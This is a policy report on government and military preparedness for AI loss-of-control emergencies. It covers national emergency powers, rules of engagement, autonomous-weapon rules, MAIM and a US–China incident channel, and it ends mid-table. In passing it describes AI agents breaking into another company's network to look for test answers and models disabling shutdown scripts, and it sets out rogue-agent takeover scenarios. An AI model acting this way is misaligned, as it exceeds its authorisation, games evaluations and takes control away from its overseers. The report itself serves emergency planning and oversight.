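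The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, thinks ministers lack powers as well as plans. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the Centre's September 2025 report, which describes the present reliance on companies' voluntary commitments as "imperfect and fragile". The Centre wants a UK AI bill that would require AI companies to report serious incidents and would let the government obtain information from them, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during a crisis. These powers would form part of a wider framework, modelled on Britain's approach to biological security, in which government and the leading AI companies regularly rehearse their response.

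The Centre's claim that the government lacks the necessary powers is probably too strong for the very worst cases, because emergency regulations under the 2004 Act can require or prohibit actions. The claim is much more convincing for the days before such a case. If agents were moving through a few companies' networks and nobody could yet show a threat of serious damage, ministers might have little more than persuasion to rely on. Many of the leading developers are American, so even a new British power might be hard to enforce against the people running the system.

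The government has called for views on its review of the 2004 Act, which is one chance to settle this. Narayan promised legislation on AI only where evidence showed serious gaps, and no bill with the Centre's emergency powers had followed by autumn 2026.

### European Union and China: firmer powers, mainly over released models

The European Commission has clearer authority over developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses.

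These are a market regulator's powers, better suited to a dangerous model on sale than to an intrusion that spreads overnight. They do not include the power to declare an emergency, which remains mainly with the member states. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have had little say over the unreleased research model in the July attack, as opposed to GPT-5.6 Sol.

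The EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside attacks with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code commits developers to define tiers of risk by what their models can do, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. Developers also estimate when their models might pass the highest tier, so that authorities can plan ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy of this general kind. It includes a promise to "halt further development" of a model at the highest risk level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI made that promise voluntarily,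 but EU law requires leading developers to have some such policy, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) pointed out.

China has gone furthest in fitting AI into its ordinary emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 puts AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, as areas that need monitoring and prevention. The country's Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases:

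1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

Local governments lead the response to emergencies in their areas, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the gravest.

In September 2025 China's national standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies the four phases to generative AI services. Under the guide, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards. The guide also sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, a classification that American providers still lack. Loss of control appears in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose 2025 update made preventing it a principle of governance.

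Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and security rather than catastrophe. Developers must register certain public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, so a model that stayed inside a laboratory would presumably escape this check, as it might in Europe. They propose that China require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to particular safeguards once a model becomes dangerously capable. Such policies would strengthen the first two phases, and Zhang and colleagues compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The comparison applies equally well to the European code, which is also more useful for preventing an emergency than for responding to one.

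### The missing threshold

American planning for AI emergencies was even less developed in 2024. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risks. They imagined a company whose new model sped up AI research until nobody could control the process, while worried employees did not know whom in government to contact. Their recommendations included a hotline staffed by experts, inspectors inside AI companies, an AI emergency unit, regular drills and clearer roles for each agency. They also wanted plans with triggers, meaning agreed signs that would put a plan into effect.

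A year later, Somani and colleagues found that governments still had no common framework for analysing loss of control, and that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also differed on how to escalate a risk.

Several of these gaps have narrowed. The October 2026 practices give a federal definition of a control incident, recommend drills and outside auditors, and list the agencies that would like developers to contact them. The EU and California require developers to report some serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. However, auditors working in partnership with a company are not government inspectors, and the Super Intelligence Force is so far not an emergency unit, though its report may settle the agencies' roles. No government has yet set the triggers for using an emergency plan. These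 matter most because the rest of a plan has no effect until someone decides to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and a team on call, but no rule required them to stop the run.

Governments and developers use thresholds for other purposes. The European risk tiers measure what a model can do, and so do the "yellow lines" and "red lines" that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, proposed with Concordia AI in 2025. These measures can show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but not whether there is an emergency, since a very capable model may be behaving well while a weaker one is inside a hospital's network. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the amount of damage, with a threshold of 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion, and CalMatters reports that the threshold for the state's reporting duty is also high. The attack on Hugging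 Face killed nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion. A government that waited for damage on that scale would miss the time when a response could do the most good.

China's severity levels come closer to what is needed because they grade actual incidents. But they are instructions for companies that provide AI services, and their list of incidents comes from a general cybersecurity standard.

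Part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about the warning signs. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control. But a threshold for an emergency response can be based on facts about the incident itself. The first is whether the developer can stop the system, and the second is whether the system has entered other organisations' networks, including any that run essential services. In July, Hugging Face could establish the second within days. Nobody could establish the first until 20 July, because nobody had connected the attack with OpenAI's agents. It would be sensible to treat that kind of uncertainty as a reason to escalate, because responders who don't know whose system they are facing can't rely on its developer to switch it off.

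A low threshold would produce false alarms, and officials who have to assemble for every suspicious test will soon stop taking the calls. But different steps can have different thresholds. A developer needs far less evidence to call a duty officer than a minister needs to use emergency powers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, which is a good reason to set the threshold for that first call very low.

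### Developers' own exercises

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system disrupts financial services, telecommunications, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. The companies are also considering how to educate Congress after a major incident, because they expect it would then try to slow or shut down AI development.

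These exercises are worth having, but it is hard to judge how much they help because they are private. Outsiders can't tell whether staff practise awkward decisions, such as stopping an expensive training run because of an ambiguous alert. A company working alone also can't test handing responsibility to a power company or a government. CNAS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both recommend exercises that include government and industry for roughly this reason.

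How useful an exercise is also depends on how well the organisation maintains what it learned. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved the work into other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the report is right, staff who would have been important in responding to the next emergency changed jobs within weeks of the previous one.

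### Limits on emergency powers

Giving governments more power to respond is also risky. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that fear of AI could lead officials to invoke emergency powers before a real emergency occurred. It was mainly concerned about US state governors. Many state laws, written for floods and enemy attacks, let a governor declare a disaster after almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

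The Cato Institute wants legislatures to set limits on emergency powers before a crisis, and uses Covid-19 as its example of what happens when they don't. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Because these limits came after governors had used the powers, the debate over them was more partisan than it needed to be.

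Under one proposal, a governor would need objective findings before declaring an AI emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company. A company's internal warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also specify which powers applied to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

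The limits on duration seem right, and they don't have to slow a response. Britain's 2004 Act already has similar limits. Emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, and lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. OpenAI took ten days to finish shutting down its models in July, so a 14-day declaration would have covered even that slow response.

The objective trigger is harder to design. It needs the threshold that governments have so far failed to agree on, and independent findings take time. METR published its findings on the July attack more than a month later. The Cato Institute replies that its reforms would not prevent a governor from acting in the first hours, but it doesn't explain how a governor would obtain a finding about the cause so quickly. One solution could be to require different findings for different powers. A governor could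 declare an ordinary emergency because the power was out, which anyone can verify, but would need an independent finding that an AI system was responsible before giving orders to its developer.

The restriction on scope could also block an order to disconnect a data centre whose owner would not or could not stop the agents running there, because the order might count as taking control of private property. A legislature that excluded commandeering without considering this case could remove a power that responders might need. Proposals for government shutdown orders, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, will have to deal with the same problem.

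The table separates arrangements already in place, including voluntary guidance, from proposals and reviews.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place: main plan or law | National Cyber Incident Response Plan; CISA's AI playbook | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | AI Act, for general-purpose models | Emergency Response Law; national plan of February 2025 |
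| In place: who declares an emergency | President or state governors | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Mainly member states | Central or local government |
| In place: who leads | Several agencies for cyber incidents; unsettled for AI | Lead department, with the COBR Directorate | Commission for the model; member states for the emergency | Local government; State Council for the gravest cases |
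| In place: information from developers | Mostly voluntary at federal level; some reports under state law | Mostly voluntary | Documents, information and access for evaluation | Registration and assessment of certain public-facing models |
| In place: loss of control named | Wider "control incident", in voluntary guidance | In the science department's risk register | In the voluntary code of practice | In a non-binding framework |
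| Proposed or under review | Super Intelligence Force's recommendations; mandatory federal reporting; California's kill switch; limits on governors' powers | Review of the 2004 Act; new powers to direct AI companies | — | Compulsory frontier safety policies |

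## Military rules on hostile intent, malfunction and accidents between states

Armed forces, unlike civilian planners, have to decide whether they may attack whatever is causing an emergency. US rules base that decision on what an opponent does or threatens to do, and almost never on motive. The rules therefore suit an AI system without hostile intent better than their wording suggests, except when a commander needs to know whose system it is.

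### From a hostile act to permitted force

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, and within what limits, they may start or continue fighting. The baseline for US forces is the standing rules of engagement, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for US military lawyers, still treated that version as current. Much of the 2005 document is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy that shows the steps for self-defence.

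1. **Find a hostile act or hostile intent.** A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other designated people or property. It includes force that directly impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. For a hostile act, the evidence is the event itself. For hostile intent, someone has to weigh all the facts known at the time, and people at any level of command may do this. "Imminent" need not mean immediate.
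2. **Give a warning, if time and circumstances permit.** The other side should get a chance to withdraw or stop.
3. **Check that force is necessary.** Necessity begins with the hostile act or intent and lasts only while it continues. Forces may pursue an attacker on the same condition.
4. **Keep the response proportionate.** It should be enough to settle the matter decisively, and may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is required.

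A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit in this way. Only the president or the defence secretary may extend this protection to foreign forces or foreign nationals. Inside the United States, a stricter set of rules covers defence on land and support for civil authorities. Commanders need the defence secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that those rules don't allow.

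US forces may also attack members of a group that the proper authority has declared hostile, without waiting for a hostile act. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift in the basis for attacking "from conduct to status".

The standing rules also account for dangerous objects that nobody hostile controls. Before firing on an aircraft in self-defence, forces should consider whether it is in distress, whether the crew knows where it is, and whether the crew is in control. A separate instruction covers hijacked aircraft and derelict ones, which nobody is flying. Pilots who intercept an unidentified aircraft should take care not to startle the people on board.

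Lawyers disagree about how far self-defence should extend, even against human opponents. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn, then a US Army colonel, wrote that the standing rules on force needed recalibrating.

### An AI agent on a military network

Suppose an AI agent gets into the network that schedules supply flights for an American base abroad. It deletes records, and the flights stop. Its traffic comes from rented servers in two neutral countries, and nobody knows who is running it.

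The base commander can disconnect the network, replace the stolen credentials and restore the records from a backup. None of these measures uses force against anyone, so the commander doesn't need to find that the agent is hostile. In many incidents they would be enough. The rules of engagement matter if the agent keeps coming back and the only way to stop it is to disable the servers it runs on.

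It is unclear whether the deletion is a hostile act. It impedes the mission, but the definition requires force, and the public text does not specify when deleting data amounts to force. The case would be easier to decide if the agent had caused an aircraft to crash.

Hostile intent is also hard to judge, because the same conduct can serve different purposes. An agent that has copied passwords but damaged nothing may be about to shut the base down, or it may be looking for clues about a test, as OpenAI's agents were when they entered Hugging Face. The rules rightly direct the commander to assess whether the conduct threatens imminent force, with the caveat that no list of indicators will fit every case.

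The warning has no obvious recipient, whereas a ship has a captain who can be reached by radio. Responders could leave a message where the AI agent would probably read it, but they couldn't rely on the agent to obey, and they wouldn't know who could order it to stop.

Necessity is also difficult to judge, because an agent can become inactive before it has finished. Many of OpenAI's agents stopped partway through the July attack while others continued. A commander watching only the ones that stopped might have concluded that the hostile act, and the authority to respond to it, had ended.

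The computer network section of the Department of Defense's rules seems to address part of this problem. Its possible measures include actions to identify the source of a hostile act, and actions that affect "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally". The space section similarly gives preference to effects that are local, reversible and temporary. This is a good principle for AI incidents, because a commander who disables the wrong server can switch it back on. The network section also lists actions that could endanger neutral people or look like American hostile intent towards forces that are not hostile. The words that introduce this list are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether such actions need higher approval or are forbidden.

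Declaring the agent hostile would not help much. The definition covers civilian, paramilitary and military forces, and terrorists, and an AI model is not obviously any of these. A declaration based on status would also be far too broad. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public when it took part in the July attack, so declaring the model hostile would have made targets of copies that people were using for unrelated tasks.

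The rules therefore give a commander a fairly good way to decide whether to respond, but not whom to respond against. The instruction on derelict aircraft is probably the best model for filling this gap. A similar instruction for software could specify who may disable an agent with no known operator, on whose servers they may do so, and how hard they must first try to find the operator.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

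The Pentagon has separate rules for failures of its own weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its requirements directly concern malfunction.

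- Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts.
- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input.
- A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not choose new targets for itself.
- The controls must show what the weapon is doing and give trained operators a clear procedure for switching functions on and off.
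- People must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

Senior officials also review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them.

The directive treats both malfunction and attack as possible causes of failure. The causes listed in its first version included human error, software coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, when that version came out in 2012. A designer has to prepare for an unintended missile launch whichever of these causes it. Plans for containing an AI system should likewise prepare for failure whatever its cause.

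The directive covers weapon systems, not general-purpose AI models, and it excludes cyberspace capabilities. It would not cover the agent on the supply network even if the Pentagon had built that agent. A general-purpose model inside an autonomous weapon would come under the directive as part of that weapon. Such use is no longer a remote possibility. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

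A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the text within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Officials were meanwhile working to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had proposed two months earlier, Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

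Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that rushing the update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He pointed out that the existing procedures keep weapons within a geographical area and allow people to terminate their use. CSIS is more concerned that the definitions are out of date, and wants the Pentagon to treat the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

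Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy say people will use them that way. This is a worry for emergency planning, where what a system can do after a fault matters more than how its owners intended to use it. A weapon that can choose its own targets needs the stronger precautions even if nobody plans to use that function.

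NATO and Britain have looser counterparts. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "governability", under which members should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle applies to military AI in general, not just weapons, but each member has to turn it into rules. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and in 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI. Countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so two allies could apply similar principles to different systems.

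### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Being able to switch a system off is useful only if somebody suspects that the system is wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft because the system had classified them as missiles.

On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the stored criteria. The criteria were broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's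 equipment for replying had probably failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. They had trained on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they had a poorer picture of the surrounding airspace than they should have.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, again after mistaking the aircraft for a missile. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery and hit its radar because he believed that an enemy radar had locked on to him.

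The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found weaknesses in how the equipment identified friendly aircraft and how units shared information. Crews ran the system largely on automatic and were trained to trust its software, which the board also criticised. That approach might suit defence against a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

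Nobody was hostile in the Tornado case, and Patriot had not exceeded its authority. The crew had good grounds to find hostile intent, given what they could see. Under the standing rules, forces judge by the facts they know at the time, and here the most important fact came from a machine. A commander who relies on an AI system to identify attackers will be in the same position. If that system labels a runaway civilian agent as a foreign cyberattack, the commander can follow every later step in the rules correctly and still respond wrongly. The best protection is probably a second source of evidence that does not depend on the same software.

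### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The Patriot mistakes happened between allies, who investigated them and accepted that they were accidents. A rival government would have less reason to believe that a mistake was an accident, and one proposed strategy would make that harder to believe.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival's project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

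Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's project to build very powerful AI threatens other states' survival. The rival may lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore act before the project succeeds. Data centres are hard to defend against missiles, and large projects are hard to protect from spies and hackers, so each state should expect rivals to disable a reckless project, and should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already and needs to be maintained.

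They give an example of an escalation ladder for such sabotage. The right-hand column of the table adds an accident that could look like each rung.

| Rung | Examples of deliberate action | An accident that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings | An agent reads another company's files while looking for test answers |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | Faulty chips, or a training run that fails for no clear reason |
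| Overt cyberattack | Attacking a data centre or its power plant, deleting code | An agent deletes a database or overloads a service |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or power plant | A fire or explosion |
| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening other assets | Several serious failures during a military crisis |

Covert sabotage of AI training is easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives "cover to many cyberattacks". For the same reason, the owner of a failed run can't easily rule out sabotage. A government that expects sabotage, and knows that good sabotage looks like a fault, may mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

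The July attack suggests how this could happen with an agent. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI company instead of Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have found stolen credentials and copied source code, and might have traced the activity to an American company's server. OpenAI did not recognise its own agents for nine days. An honest American denial during that time would have been mistaken, and Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the later correction.

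The proposal does include safeguards. Under the proposal, states should make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that none mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider conflict. They should develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles, and put data centres far from cities. They should also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project keeps to agreed limits, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The proposal also mentions joint off-switches.

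The clear escalation ladder probably helps least with accidents. A government can use it to understand what an act of sabotage would mean, but not to determine whether an event was sabotage. It may even make things worse, because a rival that has announced its readiness to sabotage becomes the obvious suspect. Inspections are much more useful, because an inspector with access to the records might show that a training run failed because of bad chips. States could agree to that access without threatening anyone's data centres.

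Critics have also questioned the nuclear analogy. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that mutual assured destruction deters an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on striking a rival before it has attacked anyone. The attacking state must judge how close a secret project is to success, and a wrong judgement starts the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

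Fear of sabotage under MAIM might make governments more careful about risky projects and so reduce the number of accidents. But it also gives them a reason to hide the accidents that do happen, because a rival's loss of control is one of MAIM's main justifications for attacking its project. A government that told a rival it was struggling to contain a system would be supplying that justification when it most needed help, or at least to be left alone.

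### Rules for accidents at sea, and for machines

States have found ways to handle dangerous accidents without settling their wider quarrels. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed one another at sea and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships watching the other side had to keep a safe distance, and crews were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies agreed to use shared signals, give advance notice of dangerous exercises, and exchange information after a collision. Their officers met every year to review incidents.

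The agreement regulated conduct that a captain could see, without limiting the size of either navy or requiring anyone to trust the other side's motives. It became part of ordinary procedure. Under the Department of Defense's standing rules, American crews recovering government property at sea must still raise the agreement's special signal when the foreign ship nearby is Russian.

In a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. It would cover uncrewed aircraft and vessels in particular, because their behaviour could surprise the other side and nobody would be on board to explain it. States could agree, for instance, on how an uncrewed ship should behave near a crewed one, and whom to contact if the uncrewed ship did something strange.

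An agreement of this kind fits drones better than software agents, because a drone has a position and usually a recognisable owner, and other ships can keep away from it. An agent in a computer network may have no position or recognisable owner, and it can enter a foreign system before anyone there knows it exists. The 1972 agreement's information exchanges after incidents and regular meetings would carry over best. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis.

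Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggests drafting agreements before a crisis. Its example is a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly in refrigeration. An American-led draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it, so they could move quickly when they agreed at Kigali in 2016. For AI, states would fix the main obligations and wording in advance, and leave the rest in modules that they could choose to suit the crisis. Existing institutions would handle as much enforcement as possible. States could also agree on "red lines" that would trigger certain procedures.

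This would be valuable in the weeks after an incident, when governments want to act and would otherwise have no draft to work from. It is less helpful in the first hours. Nobody can ratify a treaty while an agent is inside a power grid, and Chatham House itself says multilateral talks are too slow for an emergency. For that stage it recommends back-channels between governments, and teams of technical experts from allied countries.

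It also recommends joint investigations, so that several states can endorse the same account of what happened. It cites Covid-19 as a warning, because evidence on the origin of the virus was incomplete and rival accounts stoked political division. AI incidents may be easier to investigate if the developer holds detailed records of what its system did. But those records belong to a private company, and a rival state will want to know who selected them, which is a serious problem.

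### The US–China incident channel

The most important channel for communicating about AI accidents, between the United States and China, is still being set up. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 meeting near San Francisco, where China's president, Xi Jinping, appeared serious about an emergency line. But at talks in Switzerland the following year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Later in 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

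Interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal. That was probably wise, given what had happened in Switzerland. The summit in Washington later that week produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly and colleagues, but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dangerous incidents and to keep talking.

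In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but other reports of his remarks are similar. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

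It is also unclear what would count as an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The July attack would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

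Triolo's lower threshold seems better for a channel meant to prevent misunderstanding. By the time a hospital has shut down, the country's government will already be looking for someone to blame. A warning sent when an agent first crosses a border can also include useful details, such as the addresses the agent is using and the credentials it may have taken. This threshold would produce many minor alerts, but technical staff could handle them without involving ministers. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would take an incident straight to the two leaders if it affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

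However, a government can pass on only what it knows. Triolo pointed out that each country would first need to make its main AI companies report serious incidents to its government. Washington still relies mostly on voluntary reports, and Australia, a close ally, did not hear of the Medicare intrusion for nearly three months. Without faster reporting by companies, a direct line to Beijing could go unused throughout an incident because nobody in Washington knew about it.

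Bessent announced a further understanding on 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him saying that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included the understanding. If both sides kept to it, it would reduce the risk that an automated system responds to an accident with an attack.

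It is hard to say what counts as human involvement. Earlier in the year, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official said that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions. But humans were also involved in the Tornado's destruction, and they had about a minute to decide and believed the system's output.

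## Deciding whether an incident is an attack, a hostile system or a fault

When a water supply or a hospital network fails and an AI system seems to be responsible, there are three broad explanations. A government or criminal group may be using the system as a weapon, the system may be working against human control on its own, or it may have overreached or broken down. Responders can take some measures without knowing which explanation is right, but others help in one case and do damage in another.

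### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise that RAND ran four times, with different participants each time. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

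The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the US government can't establish who is responsible. In the second, a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their motives.

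In the first turn, the response that participants wanted depended on whom they suspected.

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war. The United States would respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI agent.** They would cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

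Participants considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help in securing networks. If Washington mobilised and then discovered that a rogue agent was responsible, it would have antagonised a government whose help it badly needed. Waiting for better evidence was also difficult, because participants who feared further attacks leaned towards more aggressive action.

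They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Participants doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a large scale. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest ones but didn't know which those were. For infrastructure, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

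In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. All four also wanted to work with China, ideally through an existing back channel. In two runs, participants discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought this could help, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

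Every group wanted to counterattack, even though they didn't know what the agents were after. Participants asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and for a better understanding of the agents' motives. But Smith and colleagues give only two sentences to telling accidents from attacks, and they don't record how participants would have wanted to respond to an accident.

The exercise is weak evidence of how a real crisis would go. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. One run had no current or former principals, and nine of its twelve participants were junior analysts. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs and didn't report how many people favoured each option. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise couldn't test whether China would cooperate. RAND chose loss of control as the basis for the scenario,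 so the exercise doesn't show how likely such an event is. The finding that the responses conflict is more reliable, because it depends more on the options themselves than on who took part.

### Seven possible warning signs

Incidents would be easier to attribute if hostile systems behaved in recognisably different ways. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose seven behaviours to watch for. They adapted their method, indications and warning, from one that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack.

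The US military defines an indicator as reflecting the "intention or capability of an adversary". IST defines it without reference to an adversary, as a possible behaviour that could signal that loss of control is approaching, such as avoiding shutdown. An indication is a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in ordinary use, such as a record of a particular model disabling a shutdown script. (IST's definition of loss of control is looser than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s, since it doesn't mention the cost of regaining control.) The distinction helps a team to separate what it fears from what it has evidence for, although an indication is evidence only of what the system did.

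The last column of the table gives a way in which each behaviour could arise without hostility.

| Indicator | What it covers | How a non-hostile system could show it |
|---|---|---|
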